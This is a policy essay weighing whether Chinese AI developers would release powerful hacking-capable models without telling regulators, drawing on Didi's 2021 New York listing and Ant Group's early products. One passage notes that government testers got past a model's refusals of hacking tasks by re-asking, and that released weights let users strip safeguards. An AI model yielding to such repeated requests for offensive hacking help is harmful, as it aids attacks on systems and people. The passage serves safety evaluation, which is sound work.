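# Would a Chinese AI developer release a major model without telling regulators first? The evidence from Chinese technology regulation

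## What counts as prior notice, and who would receive it

China has no general law on artificial intelligence. Several regulators share oversight under separate rules on cybersecurity, recommendation algorithms, synthetic content and public chatbots, according to *AI laws and regulation in China*, a guide from the international law firm CMS. Companies must file documents with some of these regulators before they do certain things. They also talk to officials informally, by phone and in closed meetings. So whether a Chinese developer would release a major model (its most capable new general-purpose model at the time) without telling regulators first depends a good deal on what counts as telling and which regulator is meant.

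Suppose a laboratory in Beijing has just trained a model that, in the laboratory's own tests, breaks into computer systems about as well as a good human specialist. An employee can publish it tonight by uploading some files. The law may require the laboratory to file with the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) first, because publication lets people abroad use the technology. If the laboratory also opens a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) too. Neither filing is mainly a report on the model's hacking ability. Other officials would also expect to be told before the release, whatever the law says, but it is harder to determine which ones.

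Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published in April, announced that the American developer was holding its model Claude Mythos Preview back from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners and more than 40 other organizations for defensive work. Chinese models were closing the gap. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the best models anyone can download trailed the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months. By December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) had reported that a model from the Beijing laboratory Moonshot AI matched an American one released in June.

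### Five meanings of "without notice"

Prior notice, in the broad sense, is any communication to a regulator before release, whether a legally required filing or informal contact. A firm can fall short of it in at least five ways.

1. *Skipped service registration.* The firm opens a chatbot, app or programming interface to the general public in mainland China without the filing that the 2023 generative AI rules require.
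2. *Skipped export registration.* The firm lets people abroad use a listed technology without first registering with MOFCOM, a duty that dates from October 2026.
3. *No informal word.* Nobody at the firm calls, messages or visits an official before the release.
4. *Undisclosed ability.* The firm makes every required filing, and makes it on time, but leaves out that the model can do something dangerous.
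5. *Defied request.* Officials know of the plan and have asked the firm to wait, and the firm goes ahead.

Skipping a required registration is a breach on its face, but keeping quiet when no filing is due is not. Failing to disclose a model's ability is harder to classify because it depends on what the form covers. When the Ministry of Commerce, 商务部 (2026), introduced the export registration, it listed the main items a firm must enter: the exporter and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. A firm could enter all of these truthfully without mentioning how the model performed in hacking tests. Defying a request differs from the other cases because the officials do know. It belongs on the list because people often mean this when they ask whether a Chinese firm would go around its regulators, and because it is the usual charge against the ride-hailing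 company Didi over its 2021 listing in New York.

An invented case shows how a developer can comply with registration rules yet leave officials poorly informed. Lantern, a laboratory in Hangzhou, plans to publish a model on Friday. On Monday its founder calls an acquaintance at the CAC and mentions the date. On Tuesday its lawyers register the export, describing a general-purpose language model for writing and coding. Lantern runs no chatbot in China, so it has no service to register, and nobody asks it to wait. It publishes the model on Friday. On Saturday a stranger finds that the model can take over a water utility's control software, which Lantern's engineers had known for a month. Lantern completed every required registration, told an official the release date and defied nobody, but it withheld the fact officials would most have wanted to know. If a rival told the CAC everything informally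 but never filed the export form, it would clearly have breached the rules, even though officials would know much more about its model.

These meanings are easily confused in forecasts. *China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 essay in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes a scenario in which the Beijing laboratory Z.ai finishes a fictional model, GLM 6, that matches Mythos at hacking. Three contributors put the chance that it would be released with minimal official intervention at 20, 35 and 45 percent. The contributor who gave the 45 percent estimate also expected that a developer would tell regulators about such abilities and seek informal approval first, for fear of a crackdown afterwards. These views are compatible because officials can know about a release in advance and still let it go ahead with little intervention.

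A public announcement at launch is not prior notice either, because it reaches the ministry at the same time as everyone else. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax said its M4 model had broken modern cryptographic schemes with no previously reported public breaks and had chained software flaws together to attack the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version. The company disclosed much more than the export form requires, but its announcement does not show whether it spoke to officials beforehand.

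The firm may also not know whether its model can hack. If it never tested for this, it has no result to disclose. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities had only begun to build a safety benchmark for AI models in July 2026, in response to concerns that included data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Until regulators settle on a test for hacking, outsiders will struggle to tell whether a firm that discloses nothing is concealing a hacking capability or is unaware of it.

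### Three ways of releasing a model

The simplest route is a public service, such as a chatbot or a phone app. The model stays on machines that the firm controls, so the firm can switch the service off. The authorities can also have it removed. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, they had more than 3,500 AI products taken down in the first phase of a 2025 campaign against misuse, including small apps and software agents.

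Access through a programming interface works the same way, except that the customer's software sends the requests. The developer can watch the traffic, refuse certain requests, ban a customer or withdraw the model. Reversing the release stops further use but cannot take back answers the model has already given. A customer who had used the model to find a flaw in a bank's systems would still know about the flaw after losing access.

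In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, the numerical values the model acquired in training, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Once the weights are published, AISI points out, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards. The safeguards may be weak to begin with. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused the institute's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack on a simulated network cost about $42 to run.

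Notice after release is therefore less useful for published weights than for a chatbot. The CAC can still order a firm to close a dangerous chatbot it first hears of a week after launch, which limits the damage to that week. If it first hears of dangerous weights a week after publication, it can warn the operators of power grids and banks and punish the firm, but it cannot get the weights back.

Developers often release the same model by more than one route, one after another. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October and its weights in November, as AISI noted. An official who had heard nothing before the launch could therefore still try the model, form a view and object before the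 developer published the weights, which cannot be undone. This makes "before release" ambiguous, because a firm might notify regulators well before publishing the weights but not before the launch.

The legal filings a developer must make also depend on how it releases the model. The service registration applies to services for the public in mainland China, and the export registration applies to technology that crosses the border. Offering a restricted model to users abroad through a programming interface will fall outside the export controls once the revised list takes effect, a MOFCOM spokesperson said in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a question-and-answer text from state television's news service. A developer that sold access only to foreign customers, and only through such an interface, would then seem to need neither filing, so it could release a very capable model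 in full compliance with both sets of rules without notifying any official.

### The regulators and their powers

Six bodies recur in the history of Chinese technology firms and their filings.

- The CAC is the lead regulator of online content, data security and public AI services, and it keeps the list of registered chatbots.
- MOFCOM controls exports of technology.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the industry ministry, promotes the AI industry and sets technical standards for it.
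- The State Administration for Market Regulation, the market regulator, handles national standards for AI products and reviews mergers.
- The China Securities Regulatory Commission, the securities regulator, oversees share listings, including Chinese companies' listings abroad.
- The People's Bank of China, the central bank, licenses payment companies, and until a reform in 2023 it also supervised financial holding companies.

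The securities regulator and the central bank have little to do with model releases, but they matter here because some of the best-known clashes between technology firms and the state were about listings and finance. Agencies also have separate responsibilities, so telling MOFCOM does not count as telling the CAC, and "the regulators knew" can mean that only one office knew.

These bodies differ in what they can do with the information. *Approval* is a regulator's decision that a firm needs before it can legally carry out the activity. *Registration* (beian or dengji in Chinese) is a filing that a firm must complete before the activity. The export system uses both. Firms may not export technologies on the prohibited list, need a license for those on the restricted list, and only have to register the contract for everything else, according to MOFCOM remarks translated in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM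 Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*.

On paper, registration is a much lighter burden than needing permission, because the firm only has to inform the state. In practice, the difference can be small. If a firm may not start until an office issues a registration number, an official can in effect refuse permission by delaying the file, without having to say so. A count of completed registrations may therefore show that firms willingly told the state their plans, or that they waited because they could not lawfully start without registering.

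*Informal guidance*, the least visible of the three, consists of wishes that officials convey in meetings or calls without publishing an order. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, July 2026) described talks between Chinese authorities and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. A manager who attends such a meeting learns what worries the officials months before any rule exists, and can easily mention what the firm is about to release. But the manager may remember as advice what the official considered an instruction. If the firm later goes ahead, outsiders have to decide whether it defied a request or misread one, usually from anonymous accounts by people with an interest in the answer.

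### Counting the quiet occasions

The well-known cases of Chinese technology firms getting into trouble for moving ahead of their regulators can't tell us how likely this is with the next model release, because we would also need to know the total number of comparable launches. If there were six such cases, the behavior would be common among twelve launches but rare among six thousand. A firm that files its papers, waits and launches gives reporters nothing to write about, so people remember only the clashes.

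Measuring how often developers release models without notice requires a *base rate*, which is how often something happened among all comparable occasions, including those that made no news. News reports can overstate the rate of violations by leaving out uneventful releases, or understate it by missing some violations. How much this matters depends on which meaning of "without notice" is at issue. The CAC publishes a list of registered services, so a researcher can compare it with the chatbots on the market and look for gaps. There is no such list for phone calls between developers and regulators. ChinaTalk remarked that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 seemed to come out without close official scrutiny, but outsiders can't tell whether a release followed a quiet, friendly call or no call.

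When the count of violations is zero, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the violation rate. If firms break a rule with probability *p* on each occasion, the chance of *n* clean occasions in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 3/*n*. So after *n* occasions without a violation, one can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Thirty launches without a violation put the rate below roughly 10 percent, but do not show that it is zero.

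The rule holds only if the occasions are independent, the rate stays the same, and an observer would have noticed a violation. None of these conditions is safe to assume here. Thirty launches by four firms in the year after a crackdown are not thirty independent occasions. If observers catch only half of all violations, the bound doubles to about 20 percent.

Every such figure also depends on the *reference class*, the set of past occasions chosen as comparable. For the Beijing laboratory about to upload its files, the class could be all product launches by Chinese technology firms since 2008, all public chatbots since 2023, or all open-weight releases of major models. The first class is huge, but it mostly contains products like payment apps, which a regulator could shut down the morning after launch. The closest match is the open-weight release of a model that hacks as well as Mythos 5,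 and according to AISI's tests, the first such release came in November 2026. A single occasion on which the event did not happen rules out only rates above 95 percent, so a usable estimate has to rely on larger, less similar classes.

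## Didi's New York listing in 2021

Didi, the dominant ride-hailing company in China, sold shares in New York in June 2021 even though officials at the CAC had reportedly wanted it to wait. Two days after trading began, the CAC put the company under review. Officials had known of the plan for months, so the episode shows much more about whether a firm would defy a request than about whether it would launch something in secret.

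Didi had strong reasons to list quickly. It handled 88 percent of China's ride-hailing trips in late 2020 but lost $1.6 billion that year, according to *How Didi’s data debacle doomed China’s love affair with Wall Street* (Chandler, McGregor and Barrett, 2021), an article in Fortune. Early investors such as the Japanese group SoftBank wanted to cash out, and Didi could show buyers a small profit from the first quarter of 2021. The politics were less favorable. Chinese authorities had halted the listing of the payments company Ant Group the previous November, and the market regulator was questioning Didi and other firms about unfair competition. In April, Didi filed confidentially with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to list.

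### From the listing to the fine

Didi's shares began trading on June 30, 2021, the day before the Chinese Communist Party's centenary. The company raised $4.4 billion, more than any Chinese company had raised in an overseas listing since Alibaba in 2014. Its executives declined to ring the opening bell and did not celebrate the listing on the company's social media account.

On the evening of Friday, July 2, the Cybersecurity Review Office, part of the CAC, announced a review of Didi on national security grounds. Didi had to stop registering new users during the review. The two-sentence announcement, translated in DigiChina's *CAC Announces ‘Cybersecurity Review’ of Ride-Hailing Giant Didi, Just After Its IPO* (2021), does not mention the listing. On Sunday the CAC ordered Chinese app stores to remove Didi's app. The shares fell 5 percent on Friday and another 25 percent on Tuesday, when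 American markets reopened after a holiday. Tuesday's fall erased about $15 billion of market value, according to *Didi’s problems with Chinese regulators lead to two U.S. shareholder suits* (Dolmetsch, 2021). The South China Morning Post reported that Chinese stores took down 26 of the company's apps during July.

Under the rules, the review should have ended within 45 days unless there were complications, but it lasted more than a year. Five months after listing, Didi announced that it would leave New York for Hong Kong, but that plan stalled in 2022. The CAC had told Didi's executives that their proposals for preventing data leaks fell short, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in The Standard's *Didi shares slump after report on suspension of HK listing plans*. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022 anyway, and its shares have since traded over the counter, directly between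 dealers. Investors had valued the company at about $67.5 billion when it listed. By March 2024 it was worth $18.8 billion, according to Capital Brief's *Chinese ride-hailing company Didi Global to face US lawsuit*.

On July 21, 2022, the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, and fined its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and its president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each. Didi's 2021 revenue was 178 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *Didi Fined $1.2 Billion for National Security and Data Violations* (2022), so the company's fine was about 4.5 percent of its revenue that year. The legal maximum was 5 percent, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi’s $1.2B Fines* (2022). Didi promised to comply strictly with the authorities' requirements, TechNode (2022) reported. Its main app returned to Chinese stores in January 2023,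 about eighteen months after the CAC ordered its removal.

The CAC justified the fine entirely by Didi's handling of data and did not mention the listing. *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (Webster, 2022) translates the agency's explanation, which lists 16 violations going back to June 2015. For example, Didi had taken nearly 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums, collected 107 million facial recognition records from passengers and stored almost 58 million drivers' identity numbers as plain text. The CAC also said the review had found data handling that seriously affected national security, but kept the details secret.

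Two of the three data laws behind the fine took effect in September and November 2021, after Didi had listed, and the 5 percent maximum comes from the later one. The CAC could apply them because it treated the violations as ongoing. Officially, the fine was for seven years of excessive data collection. But the timing suggests that the listing triggered the process, since the review opened two days after trading began and the next companies to face one had also just listed in New York. It is impossible to say how much smaller the fine would have been if Didi had waited.

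### What officials had told Didi

Press accounts agree that officials raised a delay with Didi before the listing, but differ on how firmly and how early. The Wall Street Journal reported that the CAC had "suggested" a delay some weeks beforehand and urged Didi to examine its network security, according to Euronews (2021). Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Edge Singapore, said regulators had "asked" Didi to delay as early as three months before the listing, in meetings with several agencies including the CAC. The American investors who later sued Didi alleged that the Chinese government had directed it to postpone, according to A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Permits Putative Class Action* (2024). Didi's position was that the CAC never explicitly warned it.

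These accounts could all have come from a single conversation. Once the review began, officials had a motive to remember being firm, while people at Didi had a motive to remember that nobody had been clear.

Didi may also have found the officials' worry strange. According to the press reports, they feared that American disclosure rules would give foreigners access to the company's data, and they thought its maps showed sensitive information. Bruce Pang, a strategist at China Renaissance, an investment bank that helped underwrite the listing, told Fortune that a listing in the United States required only "some financial disclosure". After the review began, a Didi vice president wrote that the company kept all its Chinese users' data on servers in China.

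The investors who sued Didi got closer to the documents than the press could. Lewis Kaplan, the federal judge in New York who heard the case, ruled in March 2024 that it could proceed. At that stage, a judge decides whether the allegations would amount to a violation if true, not whether they are true. Didi then identified more than 40,000 relevant documents and submitted them to Chinese authorities for permission to hand them over. It withheld about 2,100 and blacked out parts of another 1,500, according to Kaplan (2025) in *In re DiDi Global Inc. Securities Litigation*. In its log, Didi described the contents of almost every withheld document as "government information", and Kaplan did not believe the company's claim that Chinese law prevented it from writing more.

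Favro's *Addressing Cross-Border Discovery*, a lawyer's review of the rulings, reports that Kaplan ordered a Didi witness to answer questions about the company's communications with officials before the listing. He also ordered Didi to give details of specific government inquiries about its data security, but he turned down a broader request about its meetings with Chinese agencies. The suit ended in a settlement, without a trial or a finding on whether anyone had told Didi to wait. In August 2025, Didi agreed to pay $740 million, and Claims Journal quoted its denial of "any allegations of fault, liability, wrongdoing, or damages". Kaplan gave the settlement final approval in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Didi's $740 Million IPO Investor Settlement Gets Court Approval* (2026).

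If the CAC gave an order, Didi defied it. The best official support for this reading is from 2022, when the CAC accused Didi of refusing to carry out regulators' "clear requirements" and of "feigning compliance" (阳奉阴违, obeying openly while resisting in private). But the CAC was describing the review's findings, chiefly about Didi's data handling, and since it kept the details secret, the accusation may have nothing to do with the listing. As Chandler and colleagues noted, the CAC also had no legal power over overseas listings and had never derailed one. That makes it hard to tell whether the CAC gave Didi an order or strong advice.

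Alternatively, Didi may have heard different things from different agencies, or not known how much weight to give the CAC's advice. Angela Zhang, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, thought the company might have underestimated the CAC's leverage because there were no public precedents for such enforcement. Bloomberg reported that several regulators conveyed the same message, which makes completely conflicting advice less likely. However, it named only the CAC, so the securities regulator may have told Didi something different.

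The evidence best fits the view that Didi understood the hint and ignored it. Thomas Gatley, an analyst at the research firm Gavekal, said that Didi went ahead because it feared a delayed listing would never happen, and he pointed to the $3 billion in share options that senior managers had received before the sale. The subdued debut suggests that Didi knew it had displeased someone, though ordinary caution in a hostile year would explain it too. On this reading, Didi mostly misjudged how severe the consequences would be.

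Gatley's second point, which matters more for AI, was that he thought the regulators acted because they did not know what weaknesses Didi's data systems had and wanted to find out before the company was exposed to the American regulator. The Journal could not establish whether Didi ever carried out the security check that the CAC had urged. The CAC knew when Didi would list but, if Gatley is right, lacked the facts about Didi's data that it needed to judge the risk. In that case, Didi resembles Lantern, the invented laboratory that told an official its release date but withheld what its model could do.

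### The legal duties in June 2021

Didi does not appear to have skipped any filing about the listing, because neither the CAC nor the securities regulator required one. The cybersecurity review rules then in force, which dated from 2020, covered purchases of network equipment and services by critical infrastructure operators, as DigiChina explained when the review began. They required no filing for a share sale abroad, but the CAC could still use them against Didi because officials could read both "critical infrastructure" and "national security" very broadly.

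Didi did not need the securities regulator's explicit approval for the sale either, because it listed through an offshore affiliate. Hundreds of Chinese companies had listed abroad this way since 2000. The arrangement, known as a variable interest entity, lets foreigners invest in sectors where China bars foreign ownership. The ride-hailing permits Didi lacked were a separate matter from approval to list.

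Didi therefore differs from a developer that broke a written rule today by ignoring the export registration. It is closer to a developer that learns in a meeting that officials would prefer it to hold back a model, when no rule requires it to. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai were in roughly that position in July 2026, during the talks about limiting foreign access to Chinese models.

### The other companies that listed that year

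On Monday, July 5, the CAC opened reviews of three more apps. Two belonged to Full Truck Alliance, which matches truckers with shipping orders and had raised $1.6 billion in New York in June. The third was Boss Zhipin, a recruitment app whose owner, Kanzhun, had raised $912 million the same month. Shen reported in *China launches cybersecurity review into more US-listed firms* that the CAC cited the same laws as in Didi's case without naming a clause that either company had broken. Both companies promised to cooperate. They had to stop registering new users, but their apps stayed in app stores.

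All three companies held data that could interest a foreign government. Didi's data showed where people traveled, and the state news agency Xinhua had used it in 2015 to compare how busy different ministries were. In 2020, 2.8 million truckers filled orders on Full Truck Alliance's platforms. Kanzhun's Boss Zhipin had 85.8 million verified job seekers. Shen reported no earlier request that Full Truck Alliance or Kanzhun delay listing, so regulators may have been punishing them only for listing at a bad time while holding sensitive data.

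Roughly three dozen Chinese companies listed in the United States in the first half of 2021. The CAC reviewed three of them that week, and only Didi was reported to have been asked beforehand to delay. These figures don't show how often Chinese firms defy their regulators, because that rate depends on how many companies officials asked to wait. Most of the three dozen probably received no such request, and any companies that agreed to wait are missing from the count because they did not list. If the CAC asked five companies to wait and four did, the rate of defiance was 20 percent. If it asked only Didi, the rate was 100 percent, but based on one case.

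### How the state closed the gap

The CAC published a draft of the missing rule on July 10, 2021, eight days after it opened the Didi review (Creemers 2021, *Cybersecurity Review Measures (Revised, Draft for Comment)*). The final version took effect on February 15, 2022. Under Article 7, an online platform that holds the personal information of more than a million users must apply for a cybersecurity review before it lists on a foreign market. The company has to file before it submits any listing papers to the foreign exchange (Creemers and Webster 2022, *Cybersecurity Review Measures (Revised)*). Its filing must include the planned listing documents and an analysis of how the listing might affect national security.

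The ordinary review can take up to 70 working days, or about 14 weeks. The office has 10 working days to decide whether a review is necessary, then 30 for a preliminary review, which it may extend by 15. Other agencies then have 15 working days to comment. If the agencies disagree, a special procedure adds another 90 working days or more, bringing the total to at least seven months. Time spent supplying extra documents does not count toward these limits. Didi went from its confidential filing in April 2021 to its first day of trading in less than three months. Under the new rule, the ordinary review alone could have taken that long before Didi filed anything in New York.

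The rule also makes conflicting signals less likely. Thirteen agencies take part, including MOFCOM, the industry ministry, the securities regulator and the Ministry of State Security. The review office circulates its draft conclusion to the relevant agencies and then sends the company a written result, so a company in Didi's position would no longer have to guess whether one official's remark reflected the state's view.

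Another clause, which isn't limited to listings, lets any of the agencies propose a review of a network product or a platform's data handling that it believes could affect national security. The review can begin once the Party's central cyberspace commission approves. Officials might stretch that power to cover an AI developer, but they would first have to learn about the release.

The rule uses a word for "foreign" that may leave out Hong Kong, and Webster had seen no public confirmation either way at the time of publication. The securities regulator's 2023 rule covers both Hong Kong and the United States. It requires companies to file with the regulator when they list abroad, including those that use offshore affiliates. The Information reported that Didi's listing was part of the reason for this rule. In late July 2023 dozens of investors, including Neil Shen of the venture capital firm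 Sequoia Capital China, met the regulator to discuss the difficulties of private investment. The filing was working much like a permit, and the investors' main complaint was how long overseas listings were taking to be approved.

Public evidence on compliance since then is limited, but it suggests that companies comply. Investors have complained to a regulator about the queue, which suggests they are waiting in it rather than listing without filing. Didi itself changed its behavior. In 2021 it listed over the CAC's reported objections, but in 2022 it stopped work on its Hong Kong listing after the CAC found its data plans inadequate. When the American court later asked for its documents, it sought permission in Beijing first. This evidence doesn't give a compliance rate, which would require a count of companies that listed abroad without filing. Such companies would have been hard to miss,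 and the banks and lawyers that handle a listing have their own reasons to check for the filing, so a clean record would show partly that companies obey and partly that they can't easily do otherwise.

### How far a listing resembles a model release

A share listing takes months and involves many outsiders. Didi needed the American regulator's permission, a prospectus and many underwriting banks. It could hardly have kept the plan from Chinese officials, so the case doesn't show whether it would have tried. An open-weight release requires none of this, so officials may hear of it beforehand only if someone at the company chooses to tell them.

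Didi's listing was also partly reversible. The company left the New York exchange within a year. Its investors lost a great deal of money, but the CAC still had time to examine the data systems and order changes. Didi's managers may have thought they didn't need to obey officials who could still act after the listing. A developer can't reason that way about published weights, because they can't be recalled. Officials who objected to a release would probably ask for a delay more firmly than the CAC asked Didi, if they knew about the release in advance.

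Outsiders know that Didi held thousands of documents about its dealings with the government because foreign shareholders sued the company. A developer that releases free model weights isn't selling shares by doing so and doesn't have to publish a prospectus. If officials privately asked it to wait and it refused, the public might never find out. The lack of a known case like Didi's among AI laboratories is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior than the lack of a second such case among listed companies.

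The CAC had power over Didi because it could stop new sign-ups to the app by issuing a short notice, and ride-hailing in China brought in about 90 percent of the company's revenue. A developer that depends on revenue from a chatbot in mainland China is just as exposed, and the size of Didi's fine gives it a reason for caution. A developer that publishes its model's weights and sells access mostly to customers abroad has much less business in China for the CAC to restrict, so officials who wanted to punish it would have to target its staff, offices or funding.

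## Ant Group's early products and halted listing

Eight months before Didi listed, Chinese authorities stopped a much larger share sale by Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate that runs the payment app Alipay. Ant had approval to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong and was two days from trading. In 2013, the same business had launched a savings product without some of the required filings, and regulators had let it continue.

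### Yu'e Bao's missing filings

Yu'e Bao (roughly "leftover treasure") launched on June 13, 2013. Alipay's customers often left small sums in their accounts between purchases, and this money earned nothing. Yu'e Bao let them move it into a money-market fund run by a little-known firm, Tianhong Asset Management. The fund placed most of the money with banks at negotiated interest rates and passed on the return. Customers could invest as little as one yuan and withdraw their money at any time.

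Eight days after the launch, the securities regulator announced that Alipay had not filed some of the accounts through which customers' money passed to the fund, or submitted its agreement with the bank that was supposed to supervise those accounts. According to China Daily's *CSRC urges Alipay to correct violations* (2013), the regulator told Alipay to file within a set time or face a penalty, but also called the product a "positive effort to explore market innovation". Alipay replied the same day that it would comply and would not suspend the service.

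Alipay failed to register some of the accounts, though it had presumably registered the others. Officials knew about the fund, because the regulator must approve any fund sold to the public before it can raise money. But they lacked the documents that would have let them trace customers' money and see which bank was overseeing it.

The rules were also new and fairly relaxed. The securities regulator's revised measures on fund sales, which had taken effect on June 1, replaced approval with registration for firms that wanted to sell funds, as the law firm Han Kun explained at the time. Under the accompanying interim rules on selling funds through e-commerce platforms, a platform had to file before starting, but a fund seller could file up to five working days after starting. Because the regulator already let some firms launch first and file later, it was unlikely to treat a late filing as serious.

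The sums also looked small. According to a teaching case from CKGSB, a Chinese business school, the product had 2.5 million users by June 30. They had put in 6.6 billion yuan, or about 2,600 yuan each, compared with 70,000 to 80,000 yuan for a typical fund investor. Some analysts at the time thought the product could never grow very large, because the idle money in Alipay accounts came to only tens of billions of yuan.

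They were wrong by roughly a factor of ten, because customers also moved in savings from their bank accounts. Yu'e Bao passed 100 billion yuan that November, according to Marbridge Daily's *Yu'e Bao Net Deposits Exceed RMB 100 Bln* (2013). It passed 500 billion by the end of February 2014. Tianhong, which had managed less than 10 billion yuan in 2012, became the largest fund manager in China. The fund peaked at about 1.7 trillion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *Tianhong's Money Market Fund Yu'e Bao Sloughs Off USD35.36 Billion in Q2*.

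By then officials had objections unrelated to the missing papers. Sheng Songcheng (2014), who headed the central bank's statistics department, argued that the fund paid such high returns partly because banks had to set aside reserves against ordinary savers' deposits but not against the fund's. He wanted the same reserve rules for both. Liu Yan, a legal scholar at Peking University, thought Yu'e Bao fully met the existing limits on money-market funds but might not have explained the risks to its customers well enough. The cap on each customer's holding did not come down sharply until 2017, when it fell from 1 million yuan to 250,000 and then to 100,000, as City News Service's *Yu'E Bao money market fund caps maximum limit for individual accounts* reported.

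The regulator forgave the missing filings when the product had about a million users and nobody expected it to unsettle the banks. Nine months later it had more than 80 million users, and closing it would have angered many savers. Alipay gained a lot from launching early, but officials could also shrink the product gradually once they changed their minds, since they could still lower a cap on deposits four years after the launch.

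### The halt of March 2014

The central bank was much less permissive with Alipay's next products. On March 11, 2014, Alipay and its rival Tencent each announced a virtual credit card, which was a line of credit inside a phone app. Their partner, China CITIC Bank, was to issue a million cards for each company. Alipay said it could approve an applicant in about a minute, using data on the person's shopping. *CITIC Bank and Alipay To Launch Online Credit Cards*, an article on Alibaba's news site Alizila, reported that the first cards would be issued the following week.

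On Thursday afternoon the central bank sent urgent letters to its branches in Hangzhou and Shenzhen, which supervised the two companies. The bank suspended the virtual cards and QR code payments in shops. In *PBOC suspends use of virtual credit cards*, He and Jiang (2014) report that an official in the payments department told them the companies had to stop "temporarily" while the bank assessed the risks. CITIC's shares fell 8 percent on Friday before trading in them stopped.

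Alipay's head of public relations wrote on Friday that the company had already given the central bank a report, according to Marbridge Daily's *PBoC Suspends Alipay, Tencent Online Credit Cards* (2014), but it is unclear whether Alipay sent it before or after the letter. The central bank seems to have known little about the cards beforehand, since it asked for a description of the products, the operating procedures, the partner companies, the way they would share profits and the plans for emergencies.

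So the announcement was probably the first detailed news of the cards that the payments department had, and it came early enough for the central bank to stop them before anyone held one. Jiang (2014) reported in *Virtual cards still 'testing', bank says* that CITIC had described the cards as "still in the testing stage". The order also covered QR payments, but those were already in use.

The central bank cited security. China had no common technical standard for the codes, and thieves were using them. Lian Jianming (2014), a reporter for Shanghai's Xinmin Evening News, described a woman in Nanjing who lost the money in her Alipay account to a hidden program after scanning a code someone had sent her. An unnamed central bank official objected that applicants for the virtual cards would skip banks' face-to-face identity checks. "It is suspension, not termination", he added in China Daily's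 *PBOC highlights virtual payment risks* (2014).

*Online Payments in China* (2014), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reported a widespread view that the central bank mainly wanted to protect UnionPay, the state-backed network that took a share of the fee when a customer paid in a shop by bank card. A QR payment could bypass UnionPay entirely. UnionPay denied that this was the motive, and Lian heard that its own staff had been phoning around to find out whether the order was real. If the suspicion was right, a complete report filed a month earlier would not have saved the cards, and might only have given UnionPay more time to object.

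The aftermath of the ban is the best evidence in Ant's history that a firm could get away with ignoring an order. Payment companies and some banks kept offering QR payments "in a regulatory gray zone", according to Caixin Global's *China to Pump Up Security of ‘Scan-and-Pay’* (2017). The central bank lifted the ban in 2016. Rules that took effect in April 2018 required a permit and set daily limits on payments, starting at 500 yuan for the least secure method. By then people were paying by phone for anything from a hospital stay to a single egg, and Alipay had more than half of the mobile payment market.

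Caixin Global does not name the companies that carried on after the central bank told them to stop, or establish whether officials had quietly agreed. The central bank had promised to let the business resume on a trial basis once the companies dealt with its concerns, so some of the apparent defiance may have been a tolerated trial. Either way, the companies did not lose the market by continuing, and the central bank eventually wrote rules for the business.

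The virtual card did not return in the same form, but in 2015 Ant officially launched Huabei, a credit line inside Alipay that served much the same purpose without a credit card or CITIC Bank. This kind of lending became one of Ant's largest businesses and was central to the regulators' objections in 2020.

### From tolerance to licensing

Yu'e Bao and QR codes may not show what a Chinese firm could do today, because finance was a permissive field in 2013. Central bank governor Zhou Xiaochuan spoke in support of Alibaba's financing platform that year, according to Shanghai Daily's *CSRC asks Alipay to submit Yu'e Bao papers for scrutiny*. At a payments industry forum in November 2014, deputy governor Pan Gongsheng credited the sector's rapid growth partly to regulators' open and tolerant attitude, and said regulators needed time to observe it. *PBOC puts brakes on online payments* (He and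 Jiang, 2014) notes that Alibaba and Tencent were celebrating two of the country's first private bank licenses in the week of the QR halt.

The reply explains the leniency over Yu'e Bao better than it explains the halt, which came in the middle of the same permissive period. Officials would overlook late paperwork for a product they liked, but they would stop a product within two days if its security worried them. A model that can break into computer systems would be closer to the kind of product they stopped.

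This tolerance declined over the next six years. Online lending platforms that matched savers with borrowers collapsed in large numbers. One of them, Ezubao, was a fraud that took about 50 billion yuan from some 900,000 people. In 2016 the central bank began a clean-up of payment companies, complaining that unlicensed operators were common and were helping underground banks and telephone fraudsters.

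The central bank also closed the gap that had nearly allowed the virtual cards to launch. Its 2017 notice on new payment products requires a bank or payment company to send it a written report 30 days before offering one. The report must describe how the product works, who the partners are, what technical standards and risk controls apply, and how the product might affect the market. The central bank had asked Alipay largely the same questions in 2014, but only after the cards were announced. This is a registration in the loose sense, since the firm does not need to ask permission, but 30 days is long enough for an official to object. Unlike the export registration for AI models, which covers recipients and prices, the report also covers the substance of the product.

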